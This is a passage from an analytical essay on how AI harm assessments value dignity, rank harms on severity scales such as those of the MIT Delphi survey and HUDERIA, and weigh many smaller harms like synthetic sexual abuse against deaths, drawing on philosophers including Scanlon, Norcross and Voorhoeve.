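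The Center for Progressive Reform, a US policy group, made a similar objection when the Department of Justice put a monetary value on preventing rape in prison. It called rape "a serious crime, not a market transaction" and argued that Congress had passed the Prison Rape Elimination Act to eliminate prison rape, not to find an optimal level of it. It also complained that the department was asking what victims would pay to avoid rape. That isn't quite accurate, because the estimate of what people would pay came from a survey of the general public about taxes, but the department also estimated what victims would accept as compensation.

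The usual reply is that budgets already trade dignity against money. The Prison Rape Elimination Act prohibited standards that would impose "substantial additional costs" on prison authorities. The Department of Justice's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) estimated that full compliance would cost $468.5 million a year, or 0.6 per cent of what the country spent on corrections in 2008, and concluded that this was not substantial. More expensive standards could presumably have prevented more rapes. Bans involve trade-offs too. An AI company could prevent its model from making nearly all fake sexual images by blocking all pictures of human beings, but hardly anyone wants that because it would also block a vast number of harmless pictures.

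These positions are easier to reconcile if the constraint applies only to what a company intends to do. A company can refuse to offer an undressing feature, however profitable it would be, and still have to decide how much to spend on stopping users from bypassing its filters. A general image model is harder to classify because its developer doesn't want it to produce sexual images of real people but knows that some users will get it to. An absolute constraint would rule out almost every image model, so a developer that releases one has accepted some risk to people's dignity and should be able to explain how much.

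### Two US rules

President Obama's Executive Order 13563 of 2011 instructed US agencies to quantify costs and benefits as accurately as possible, but it also let them consider values that are difficult or impossible to quantify, including human dignity. In a blog post titled *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky*, the legal scholar Eric Posner points out that the order implicitly allowed an agency to issue a rule that fails a formal cost-benefit test if the rule advances dignity.

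The easiest way to include dignity is to mention it without giving a number. Officials did this in the prison rape assessment, where they described constitutional rights as an expression of the country's commitment to dignity and equality, and said these values "stand paramount" among the benefits they could not quantify. This method is weak because an agency could say the same about a rule costing ten times as much.

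In *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, Bayefsky opposes putting a price on dignity, while recognising that a price would prevent agencies from using an abstract word to justify an expensive rule. Bayefsky instead recommends "qualitative specificity", which means spelling out what is at stake. For an image generator, "risks to dignity" would be too vague. A specific entry would include how many people are shown, whether they are children, whether viewers could recognise them, who has seen the images and whether anyone can remove them.

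Break-even analysis requires a little more arithmetic. The analyst calculates how much the unpriced benefit would have to be worth for the measure to pay for itself:

required value per case = (cost − priced benefits) ÷ number of cases

In 2010, the Department of Justice used this method in new standards for accessible buildings. One requirement gave wheelchair users more space beside the toilet in single-user toilet rooms. For rooms with doors that open outwards, the department had to justify an annual cost of $32.6 million, and it expected people with the relevant disabilities to use the improved rooms 677 million times a year. The requirement would break even if these users valued safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under 5 cents a visit, and the department was confident that they valued them more highly. For rooms with doors that open inwards, the cost was $19.14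 million for 8.7 million visits, or $2.20 a visit.

When agencies cannot fully quantify a rule's benefits, Sunstein (2024) recommends that they quantify what they can, acknowledge what they cannot, and use this kind of break-even analysis to decide what to do. Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, when the department issued both rules, so the recommendation is partly a defence of existing practice. The method works well when the required value is obviously low or obviously high, but it would have been much less helpful if the result had been $200 a visit. An agency that approves a rule on this basis also accepts that the benefit is worth at least the break-even value, here 5 cents, which covers safety as well as dignity.

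In the prison rape rule, officials assigned a dollar value to the harm itself. They first used a survey by the economist Mark Cohen and colleagues, which asked Americans how much extra tax they would pay to reduce various crimes in their communities by 10 per cent. The answers implied a value of $237,000 for each rape or sexual assault prevented, or about $310,000 in 2011 prices. The officials then estimated what it would take to compensate a victim, adding up the costs of medical and mental health care and using jury awards to value pain and suffering. For the most serious abuse, this came to $480,000 per adult victim and $675,000 per juvenile.

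The US Department of Justice estimated that 209,400 people had been victims of sexual abuse in US prisons, jails and juvenile facilities in 2008, and that eliminating such abuse would be worth about $52 billion a year. It calculated that its standards for preventing this abuse would break even if they spared 1,671 people a year, about 0.8 per cent of the total. Under other assumptions, the break-even number was as high as 2,329. The department did not try to predict how much abuse the standards would prevent.

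Dividing $468.5 million by 1,671 gives an average of about $280,000 per victim, which is lower than $480,000 because it includes milder forms of abuse. If the standards spared only 1,000 people a year, the priced benefits would be $280 million. Dignity and the other unpriced benefits would have to make up the remaining $188 million, or $188,000 per victim. A regulator could reasonably doubt that they are worth that much, though it is hard to doubt that avoiding humiliation is worth 5 cents.

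### What willingness to pay leaves out

The prison case also shows why public surveys are a poor guide to dignity. Officials considered whether people might pay less to prevent the rape of a prisoner than the rape of someone else. They refused to reduce the figure because Congress had passed the act partly to counter the view that prisoners matter less. They treated equal dignity as a limit on which public preferences could count, so it affected the figure before anyone tried to put a value on dignity itself. An AI developer could face the same problem if a survey found that people would pay less to protect sex workers from fake images than to protect teachers.

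Another organisation asked the department to double the monetary figure because the government has a special responsibility for people it locks up. Officials agreed that abuse in prison has a constitutional dimension that other abuse lacks, but they found no evidence for any particular increase. They left the figure unchanged, so it included nothing for the dignitary harm specific to prisons.

In *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis*, Posner and Sunstein (2017) argue for surveys on the grounds that people lose welfare when others are wronged, that this loss may be large, and that willingness to pay is the best way to measure it. They also say that this loss is not the main reason to protect moral values. This distinction matters in case A. A survey might find that the public would pay £500 to prevent each secret image. If people later got used to such images and would pay only £5,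 the public's loss would have fallen by 99 per cent, but the person in the picture would be no less wronged.

### Recording only the remainder

An assessor who adds an entry for dignity can easily count the same suffering twice. Humiliation causes anxiety and depression, which the health calculation already includes. If the assessor also describes the victim's shame and sleepless nights under dignity, they count toward case C twice. Public attitudes can also be counted twice. Officials in the prison assessment explained that willingness to pay captures the value people place on living in a society with less crime, then listed that value again among the benefits without a price. This matters less for their preferred estimate, which used victims' compensation, but anyone who combined the $310,000 with the full list would count that value twice.

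Assessors can separate dignitary harms from health harms by asking what would remain if the victim had felt nothing. The unauthorised image would remain, as would any loss of standing among people who saw it, and both belong under dignity. Fear that the image will reappear belongs under health, and a lost job belongs under economic harm. If the disability weight for mild distress seems too low, the assessor should correct the weight rather than compensate for it under dignity.

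The next table applies this to 10,000 victims, using invented numbers of people and the earlier DALY estimates. It assumes that other people have seen the images in cases B and C.

| Group | People | DALYs each | Total DALYs | Entry under dignity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, image kept private | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 images made |
| Case A, image shared | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 made and shared |
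| Case B | 2,500 | 0.067 | 168 | 2,500 made and shared |
| Case C | 500 | 1.98 | 990 | 500 made and shared |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,158 | 10,000 made, 6,000 of them shared |

Each person in case C gets the same dignity entry as someone in case A whose image the maker shared, because the DALYs already include the depression. Images the maker kept private have their own row so that a reader who agrees with Story and Jenkins can leave them out. The total of 1,158 DALYs equals about 17 deaths of young people, and 70 per cent of the victims add nothing to it.

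The remainder depends on the health or wellbeing measure. Life satisfaction already reflects social losses that the victim knows about, so an assessor who uses WELLBYs should put less under dignity than one who uses DALYs. If the assessor has a price for the whole wrong, perhaps from a survey, the health loss has to come off it:

remainder = value of the whole wrong − value of the health loss

Suppose respondents who have read about the typical consequences value preventing one such image at £20,000. The average health loss in the table is 0.116 DALYs, worth about £8,100 at the Home Office's £70,000 per year of health, which leaves £11,900 for harms the health measure does not record. Adding the full £20,000 to the health loss would count that loss twice and give £28,100, 40 per cent too much.

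Without such a survey, the assessor can use break-even analysis. If a safeguard that prevented all 10,000 images cost £90 million, its health benefits would cover about £81 million. To justify the other £9 million, preventing the dignitary harm would have to be worth £900 per person protected. An assessor who thinks that private images wrong nobody would count only 6,000 people, which raises the required value to £1,500 per person.

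## Severity scales that rank harms without a common unit

Many AI risk frameworks sort harms into levels to avoid setting an exchange rate between them. An assessor who rates both a death and a large data leak "substantial" never has to say how many leaks equal one death. But putting two harms on the same level still compares them, and an auditor can often work out the comparison. Some scales define each level separately for each kind of harm. Others, which come from human rights practice, apply the same few criteria to any violated right.

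### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a side-by-side table to ask 272 experts how much harm 24 AI risks would do in the five years to 2030. The study, led by researchers at MIT, followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, each expert spread 100 points across five levels of severity for every risk they knew about. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming practical, cost-effective precautions.

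The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if no new precautions were taken. The risks with the highest average severity were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The experts expected precautions to lower the severity of every risk, but five still had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and none fell below 5 per cent.

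"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe therefore covers all three kinds of harm, not just deaths. Saeri and colleagues caution that the experts they surveyed are not trained forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI.

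### The exchange rate in each row

The severity table has ten columns. Five cover material harm: injury and death, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure and the environment. The other five cover toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, violations of rights, harm to democracy, and loss of privacy. The extract below shows four of the columns and leaves out the lowest severity level.

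| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, minor | Injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Hate speech or false stories affecting thousands | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3, substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million | Targeted harassment or incitement to violence affecting thousands | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
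| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Nationwide disinformation, mass radicalisation | Data on more than 1 million people |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Breakdown of truth and trust | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

Level 2 excludes deaths, so "casualties" at level 3 presumably means people killed. Level 3 starts at one death, a loss of $1 million, or a leak of data on 1,001 people. Level 4 starts at 100 deaths, a loss of $100 million, or a leak affecting just over a million people. The rate for money is still $1 million per death, but the rate for privacy rises from about 1,000 people per death to about 10,000. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. That is $100,000 per death, and the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million is 142 times as high.

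These rates apply only at the boundaries between levels. Within level 3, one death can share a row with a leak affecting a million people, and 99 deaths can share it with a leak affecting 1,001, so the row is compatible with any rate from about ten people affected per death to a million. An auditor should calculate the rates at the boundaries, because whoever wrote the table had to choose a number there.

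Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression but don't offer an answer. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. During testing, they raised the threshold for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. This left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level.

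### What the table leaves out

The scale has no column for psychological harm, although Saeri and colleagues write in their design notes that they wanted one that covered it. Other columns can capture some of it. The 10,000 victims of synthetic sexual abuse in the previous section would probably reach level 3 as targeted harassment, a violation of rights or a breach of privacy. Their lost health was equivalent to about 17 deaths, which is also level 3, but that level covers anything from one death to 99, so the agreement means little. The columns record what was done and to how many people, so 10,000 instances of case A, in which the victim never finds out, get the same level as 10,000 instances of case C, in which the victim becomes lastingly ill.

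Depression that develops during months of chatbot use is harder to classify. Nobody has harassed the user or leaked their data, so an assessor may find no suitable column for the harm. If the user dies by suicide, that one death moves the harm straight to level 3.

The experts also had to combine the columns. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that publishes the study's data, they were to use the highest level whenever a risk could cause several types of harm:

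severity = highest of the ten levels

An AI product that causes one death would be rated level 3, and so would one that causes one death, harasses 5,000 people and loses its customers $50 million, because the overall rating is the highest of the ten category levels. This rule prevents some double counting, since one fake sexual image could otherwise score as toxic content, a rights violation and a privacy breach. But it also discards separate harms to different people. This matters more as incidents become more complicated, and MIT reports that incidents with moderate or high scores in several categories almost doubled between 2023 and 2024. An auditor should ask for all ten levels as well as the highest one.

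The list of risks also obscures synthetic sexual abuse by grouping it with other harms. Saeri and colleagues place "humiliating or sexual imagery" in their category for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and child sexual abuse material under exposure to toxic content. An expert rating the first category will probably think mainly of scams, and if the money lost to scams already reaches level 4, the images cannot raise the score. Incident counts have the same problem. MIT's *Incident Timeline* shows the category's share of reported incidents rising every year from 2021 to 2025, but the category figure alone does not show how much of the rise came from sexual images.

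One result suggests that experts worry about harms the table doesn't measure well. Overreliance and unsafe use, the category that includes emotional dependence on AI, ranked eighth out of 24 when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues say the gap may reflect concerns that the scale does not fully capture. It may also arise, they say, because everyone could vote on top concerns but only people with relevant expertise rated severity, and a risk may look more worrying to outsiders.

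### Where the table came from

In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, a report from the Georgetown research centre CSET, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) divide harm into tangible harm, which other people can observe and verify, and intangible harm, which others usually can't. They class psychological harm as intangible but leave it off their suggested list of categories, which they drew from incidents that CSET's annotators had reviewed. They say other users could add it.

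When Hoffmann and Frase adapted the framework to a public database of AI incidents, they chose to track certain intangible harms because these were fairly common, interested policymakers, and could be identified by annotators with reasonable certainty. The last reason is the strongest, since a news report may describe a fake image in detail without mentioning whether the victim became depressed. Yet their own example of an intangible harm is deepfake pornography, which they describe as resulting in damage to reputation and psychological harm. Neither of these is on their suggested list of intangible harms. An earlier CSET scheme, preserved on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, did have a category for psychological harm.

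CSET's framework had no severity levels, since Hoffmann and Frase left severity to future work. Simon Mylius added them for a tool that uses a language model to rate incident reports. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), he estimates that about a fifth of incidents may have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, with more disagreement in the categories that have no numbers. He does "not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". The levels are for comparing one privacy breach with another, or one financial loss with another.

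The Delphi study used the adapted table to take the highest level across ten columns, which makes sense only if level 4 in one column is worse than level 3 in every other. Mylius declined to make that kind of comparison. Saeri and colleagues call the table the best they could find and recommend a separate study in which experts would agree on the levels.

Later designers have filled some of the gaps. MIT's incident tracker now has columns for psychological harm and for child sexual exploitation. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) has headings for psychological harm and for harm to reputation or identity. These categories make the harms visible, but someone must still decide how many cases of lasting depression belong at the same severity level as 1 to 99 deaths.

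### Scoring violations of rights

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, tell companies that cannot address every harm to human rights at once to start with the most severe. A company judges severity by scale, meaning how grave the harm is; scope, meaning how many people it affects; and irremediability, meaning how hard it is to restore the victims to a position at least as good as before. A harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone. The Principles treat severity as relative to the company's other harms, so a company ranks its harms rather than giving each an absolute score. Under the Principles, a company also can't offset a violation by doing good elsewhere.

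The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, applies similar tests to AI in HUDERIA, a voluntary method that its committee on AI adopted in November 2024. Assessors first study the system and the setting in which people will use it, and consult those it may affect. They then judge each possible harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and plan how to prevent or reduce it.

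Cases A and C could reasonably be scored as follows.

| Test | Case A, image kept private | Case A, image shared | Case C, image shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Moderate: loss of control over one's image | High: also loss of privacy and standing | Very high: also lasting illness |
| Scope | One person | One person | One person |
| Can it be put right? | Largely, if the maker deletes it | Hardly, since copies may survive | Hardly; treatment may help, but can't give back the years of illness |
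| Probability, for an image model with weak filters | High | High | Lower, since most victims may not become lastingly ill |

Severity scales have a place for case A, which scores zero in DALYs, and can rank mental injury very high. In a 2022 proposal for the Council of Europe, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London described four levels of gravity. The top level includes both loss of life and irreversible injury to a person's psychological or moral integrity. The second covers significant and lasting damage to dignity, autonomy or integrity, and the third covers temporary damage. Case C would fall in one of the top two levels, depending on whether the victim can recover. Case B would fall in the third because the anxiety passes.

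The rights tests give no rule for trading one test off against another. A developer may have to choose between a filter that prevents 10,000 instances of case A and one that prevents 100 of case C. The first harm is greater in scope and the second in scale, or gravity. Some assessors would score each test and add up the points, but that brings back an exchange rate. If each extra point for scope stands for ten times as many people, then an extra point for scale counts as much as a tenfold increase in victims, and probably nobody chose that rate deliberately.

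Even without a common unit, an auditor can check much of how a harm was scored. Two people should score the same harm separately and write down their reasons for each test, so that disagreements are visible. The auditor should also check whose harm counts towards scope, because this depends on what is being scored. The scope of a single complaint about an image model is one person, while the scope for the whole model is everyone whose picture users have altered with it.

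### AI Harmonics

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) try to rank whole categories of harm by order of severity alone, without estimating how much worse one is than another. They start from 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, made in March and April 2024, which record the kind of harm and the group it affected. They then rank harm to nine groups from least to most severe: artists and content creators, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, the public sector, and the general public.

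For each category of harm, they plot the share of annotations that fall on each group and calculate the area under the curve. The calculation looks complicated, but with nine groups it reduces to

score = (average rank of the groups affected − 0.5) ÷ 9

The table gives the scores for seven of the nine categories. The last column shows how much each score could change if the nine categories were put in any other order.

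| Category of harm | Score | Average rank of those affected | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 8.2 | 0.13–0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 7.1 | 0.13–0.86 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 7.1 | 0.19–0.80 |
| Emotional and psychological | 0.70 | 6.8 | 0.18–0.81 |
| Reputational | 0.67 | 6.5 | 0.23–0.76 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 5.3 | 0.19–0.80 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 5.1 | 0.35–0.67 |

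Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention. They put political harms first because these fall mostly on groups at the top of the list, such as the general public, and physical harms second because these often fall on vulnerable groups and users, who also rank fairly high. But physical and psychological harms have the same score to two decimal places, so the results don't support ranking physical harm clearly above psychological harm.

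The score reflects who is harmed but not how badly. A bruise and a death count equally if they happen to members of the same group. The number of incidents doesn't affect the score, so a category with a single incident affecting the general public would score 0.94. The score also depends heavily on how annotators label the people harmed. If they recorded every person in a fake sexual image as a "subject", that category would score 0.17, but if they recorded them all as members of vulnerable groups, it would score 0.72.

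Vei and colleagues describe the order of the groups as illustrative and invite users to change it. They found that the ranking of harms barely changed when they swapped up to five pairs of neighbouring groups or deleted a fifth of the annotations. Small disagreements therefore have little effect, but reversing the order would give political harm a score of 0.15 and put it last, as the last column of the table shows. The method also assumes that the groups are evenly spaced, because an average of ranks treats the step from artists to subjects as equal to the step from the public sector to the general public.

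A newer paper, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), uses more suitable data, namely nearly 45,000 severity ratings of the harms themselves from MIT's tracker. The ratings cover direct, indirect and inferred harm, but only in the original ten categories, so psychological harm is missing again. Mylius's warning about his levels also applies to any comparison between categories.

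### How the public ranks online harms

Another way to order harms is to ask people, as Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues did in a 2021 study. They interviewed 52 people and had them sort cards describing harmful online content. The participants distinguished physical, emotional, relational and financial harm, and judged severity by eight considerations, including the harm's scale and urgency, the intent behind it and the victim's vulnerability. Relational harm, which includes damage to reputation, is the closest of the four to a loss of standing, and none of the Delphi study's columns covers it directly.

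In the same year, Jialun Aaron Jiang and colleagues published a survey of 1,696 internet users in eight countries. People in different countries disagreed considerably about which content was worse. In every country, though, perceived severity rose roughly exponentially towards the top of the ranking, so the worst two items were much further apart than two mild ones. A company with users worldwide should therefore be wary of applying one country's ranking everywhere, and of assuming that the steps in any ranking are equal.

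In a 2024 study, Natalie Grace Brigham and colleagues asked 315 Americans about synthetic images made without consent. Respondents strongly objected to making sexual images of this kind and objected even more to sharing them. This supports recording private and shared images separately, as in the table for cases A and C. But these studies mostly measure reactions to a description of content or conduct, not how ill victims become.

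### Averages and totals

Saeri and colleagues calculate each risk's average severity by scoring the levels from 1 to 5. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers both average 3.49, although the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 per cent for the first and 16.6 per cent for the second. The averages don't show this difference because the scoring makes the step from level 4 to level 5 the same size as the step from level 1 to level 2.

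In a more extreme example, one risk is certain to cause level 3 harm, and another has an even chance of causing level 1 or level 5 harm. Both average level 3, but if the harm is physical, the first kills at most 99 people, while the second has an expected death toll of at least 500,000.

When a severity scale only ranks harms, totals depend on how many points each level is given. Suppose one product causes three incidents at level 3, and another causes one at level 4 and two at level 1. If the levels count as 1 to 5 points, the first product scores 9 and the second scores 6. If level 4 counts as 10 points instead, the second scores 12 and becomes the worse of the two. Both scoring systems keep the levels in the right order, so the ranking gives no basis for choosing between them.

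It is safer to report how many incidents reached each level, or the chance that a risk reaches at least level 4, because neither depends on the distance between levels. The Delphi study publishes the full spread of its experts' answers, so readers can do this themselves. But an assessor who needs to know whether 10,000 level 2 harms are worse than one level 4 harm has to choose a weight, because a ranking doesn't provide one.

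## Adding many smaller harms and comparing them with deaths

Once an assessor has chosen a loss for each case, simple arithmetic shows how many cases equal a given number of deaths:

cases that equal the deaths = deaths × years lost per death ÷ DALYs lost per case

California's law and OpenAI's governance framework both set their threshold at more than 50 deaths. If each person who dies would have lived another 40 years, 50 deaths amount to 2,000 DALYs. If a case of synthetic sexual abuse averages 0.1 DALYs, 20,000 cases amount to the same total. The table labels each assumption and shows how the answer changes when only that assumption changes.

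| Assumption | Value used | Other plausible values | Cases equal to 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years lost per death | 40 | 20 to 70 | 10,000 to 35,000 |
| DALYs lost per case | 0.1 | 0.015 (mild anxiety for six months) | 133,000 |
| DALYs lost per case | 0.1 | 0.8 (moderate depression for two years) | 2,500 |
| Share of cases that would not have happened without the model | 100% | 20% | 100,000 |

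The loss per case, which comes from the disability weights, affects the result most. Its highest value is 53 times its lowest, compared with 3.5 times for the years lost and 5 times for the model's share.

UNICEF Innocenti estimated that about 1.1 million children in nine countries were victims in one year. Twenty thousand is less than 2 per cent of that number, and 133,000 is about 12 per cent. The abuse in those countries therefore causes a greater loss of health than 50 deaths, for any of these losses per case. Whether one developer's model causes that much harm depends on how many of the images it produced and how many offenders would otherwise have used another tool.

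The average loss also has to match the group it is applied to. In the section on dignity, the invented group of 10,000 victims lost an average of 0.116 DALYs each, but the 3,000 who found out about the image lost an average of 0.39. Surveys include only victims who know about the image, so an assessor who uses 0.1 for the victims they count is assuming a milder mix of reactions than among those 3,000.

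### Adding a small chance of a disaster

For a disaster that may never happen, the assessor multiplies the loss by its probability:

expected DALYs per year = yearly chance × deaths × years lost per death

A 1 per cent yearly chance of a million deaths gives 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 40 = 400,000 expected DALYs, the same as 4 million cases of abuse at 0.1 DALYs each. The last column of the next table gives the yearly chance of a million deaths at which the expected loss would equal the loss from 1.1 million cases of abuse.

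| DALYs per case | Cases equal to a 1% chance of a million deaths | Break-even chance for 1.1 million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 27 million | 0.04% (1 in 2,400) |
| 0.1 | 4 million | 0.28% (1 in 360) |
| 0.8 | 500,000 | 2.2% (1 in 45) |

Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent and the loss per case at 0.1 should therefore regard the disaster as nearly four times as large a problem as the abuse in those nine countries. Worldwide figures could change the comparison. If UNICEF Innocenti's average rate of 2 per cent held everywhere, which nobody has shown, there would be 4 million cases among 200 million children, and more children than that use the internet.

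The comparison now depends more on the probability of the disaster than on anything else. One person may think the yearly chance is 1 in 10 and another 1 in 10,000. At 0.1 DALYs per case, the first should equate the risk with 40 million cases a year and the second with 40,000. The size of the disaster is nearly as uncertain, and a billion deaths at a chance of 1 in 100,000 gives the same expected loss as a million deaths at 1 in 100. Researchers could narrow the range for the loss per case by following a few thousand victims for several years, but no comparable study could narrow the range for the disaster's probability or size.

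A developer choosing between safeguards needs to know how much each would reduce a harm as well as how large the harm is. Cutting the yearly chance of a million deaths from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would avert 40,000 expected DALYs. Industry-wide filters that prevented half of the 1.1 million cases would avert 55,000. On these figures the filters do more good, even though the disaster is the larger harm.

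### Scanlon's transmitter room

All of this assumes that harms to different people add up. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example against that assumption in 1998. Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, where equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by shutting off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if they wait.

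Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching, and most people seem to agree. If 100 million people were watching, they would together miss about 2,850 years of football, but no viewer would miss more than fifteen minutes.

Scanlon's contractualism explains why that total should not count. An act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and a person can reasonably reject a principle only because of how it affects them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this second requirement the individualist restriction. Viewers cannot pool their complaints, so the comparison is between Jones's shocks and one viewer's loss of fifteen minutes.

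A strict ban on pooling causes problems when the harms are equal or nearly equal. In a case based on a 1977 article by John Taurek, a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or one swimmer on another. Each of the six has the same complaint about being left to drown, so the ban seems to imply that the lifeguard should toss a coin. Contractualists reply that the lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and that tossing a coin would treat the other four as if they weren't there.

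That reply doesn't work when the harms are slightly unequal. Derek Parfit's writing suggests a choice between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people each suffering it for one day less. The one person has the strongest individual complaint, but hardly anyone would spare that person rather than the million.

### From broken ankles to a death

Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that enough mild headaches are worse than one death. He reasons that some number of severe mutilations is worse than one death, and that some larger number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations. The series continues down through broken ankles and mild sprains to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, some vast number of headaches is worse than the death.

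Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. One way to reject a step is to say that death is worse than any number of lesser harms, but this implies that one death is worse than the mutilation of everyone in the universe. If the steps don't combine, C could be better than A, and whichever of the three outcomes someone chose, another would be better.

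In *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) replies that the main argument depends on a false assumption. The series needs to reach headaches in a finite number of steps, but it might never get there if each step down were smaller than the last. In practice, this reply doesn't much help someone comparing depression with death, because the steps between them are few and fairly easy to describe.

Norcross also points to a trade-off that most people already accept. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives and mainly cause inconvenience, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose it. Norcross considers eight ways in which speed limits might differ from the headache case. One is that drivers may have accepted the risk, but cars also kill pedestrians and children who had no say. Another is that governments do not intend the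 deaths, but most people would object to letting a baby drown in order to deliver a headache cure on time, even though that death is not intended either. Carlson doubts this analogy too. The analogy is strongest for policies that slightly raise a risk for a large population, and weaker where a known person is about to die.

A framework could add up harms and still favour the people who stand to lose most. If it gave double weight to each year lost through death, 50 deaths would equal 40,000 cases instead of 20,000. But enough headaches would still outweigh a death, though it would take more of them.

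### Counting only harms that are close enough

Many philosophers want to say that a large number of grave injuries can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon as saying that numbers matter when a lesser harm is serious enough to be morally "relevant" to the greater one. Frances Kamm's similar principle excludes gains and losses that are too small to consider when someone else has much more at stake.

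*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) gives the fullest version, called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Each person who stands to gain has a claim to be helped, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. The decision-maker drops any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing against it, then chooses the option that satisfies the remaining claims with the greatest total strength.

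Voorhoeve (2015) argues in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* that a harm counts against a death only if you may avoid that harm yourself rather than save a stranger's life. You may use your own resources to avoid becoming paraplegic, though it would be admirable to save the stranger instead, so paraplegia counts. You may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches don't count, however many there are.

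Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list. About 64 per cent took the middle view, that enough cases of paraplegia should take priority over one death but no number of headaches should. Another 31 per cent would save the one life in both comparisons, and 4 per cent thought that enough of either harm could outweigh the death. Voorhoeve acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative even of philosophers, but the survey does show that the middle view appeals to more people than the few who have defended it in print.

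### Which of the three cases count against a death

Voorhoeve's test gives a fairly clear result in two of the three cases of synthetic sexual abuse. Few people would say you may let a stranger die to avoid the passing anxiety in case B. In case A, letting a stranger die to stop someone from making a secret picture of you seems even harder to defend, though it is a little easier if the maker would send the picture to everyone you work with.

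Case C, the lasting illness, is borderline. Five years of moderate depression amounts to 1.98 DALYs, far less than the roughly 15 DALYs from 50 years of paraplegia with treatment. But it is about the same health loss as 50 years with a missing arm and a prosthesis, and writers on this subject often treat a lost limb as serious enough to count against a death. Someone who would allow a person to keep an arm even if a stranger dies as a result should probably say the same about avoiding five years of depression, and more confidently if the depression is severe.

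| View | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add all losses of health | Adds nothing | About 30,000 equal 50 deaths | About 1,000 equal 50 deaths |
| Compare one person with one person | Never outweighs a death | Never outweighs a death | Never outweighs a death |
| Add only harms close enough to death | Almost certainly does not count | Probably does not count | Probably counts |

Case A counts for more under Scanlon's theory than in DALYs. His theory allows people to object to how a principle treats them even if the principle does not reduce their wellbeing, so the person in the picture has a complaint, though a weaker one than someone who will die. Voorhoeve's principle, as stated, deals only with health and with harms that nobody caused. An assessor who applies it to abuse has to decide whether being wronged by another person strengthens the victim's claim.

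The middle view also makes averages misleading. An average loss of 0.1 DALYs could mean that all 20,000 victims have moderate anxiety for nine months, or that 1,000 of them have case C and the rest lose nothing. The total is about 2,000 DALYs either way, but nobody in the first group has a claim that counts against a death, while 1,000 people in the second may. A reader who holds the middle view therefore can't use a result published only as an average.

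### Trouble with mixed groups

Most examples of the middle view involve two groups, and everyone within a group faces the same harm. Tomlin shows that the view is ambiguous when harms within a group differ. To count, a claim might have to be close in strength to the strongest claim in the whole decision, or only to the strongest claim on the opposing side.

Suppose a lifeboat crew can save 100 people from a mild impairment or ten people from a severe one. A mild impairment is serious enough to count against a severe one, and the 100 together outweigh the ten, so the crew heads for the 100. On the way, the crew learns that the larger group also includes a dying person. If a claim counts only when it is close in strength to the strongest claim in either group, the mild impairments no longer count, because they are too small compared with a death. The choice is now between one death and ten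 severe impairments, and Tomlin assumes that the ten impairments outweigh the death. The crew must therefore turn around and save the ten, even though the only change is that the larger group includes a dying person as well as the 100.

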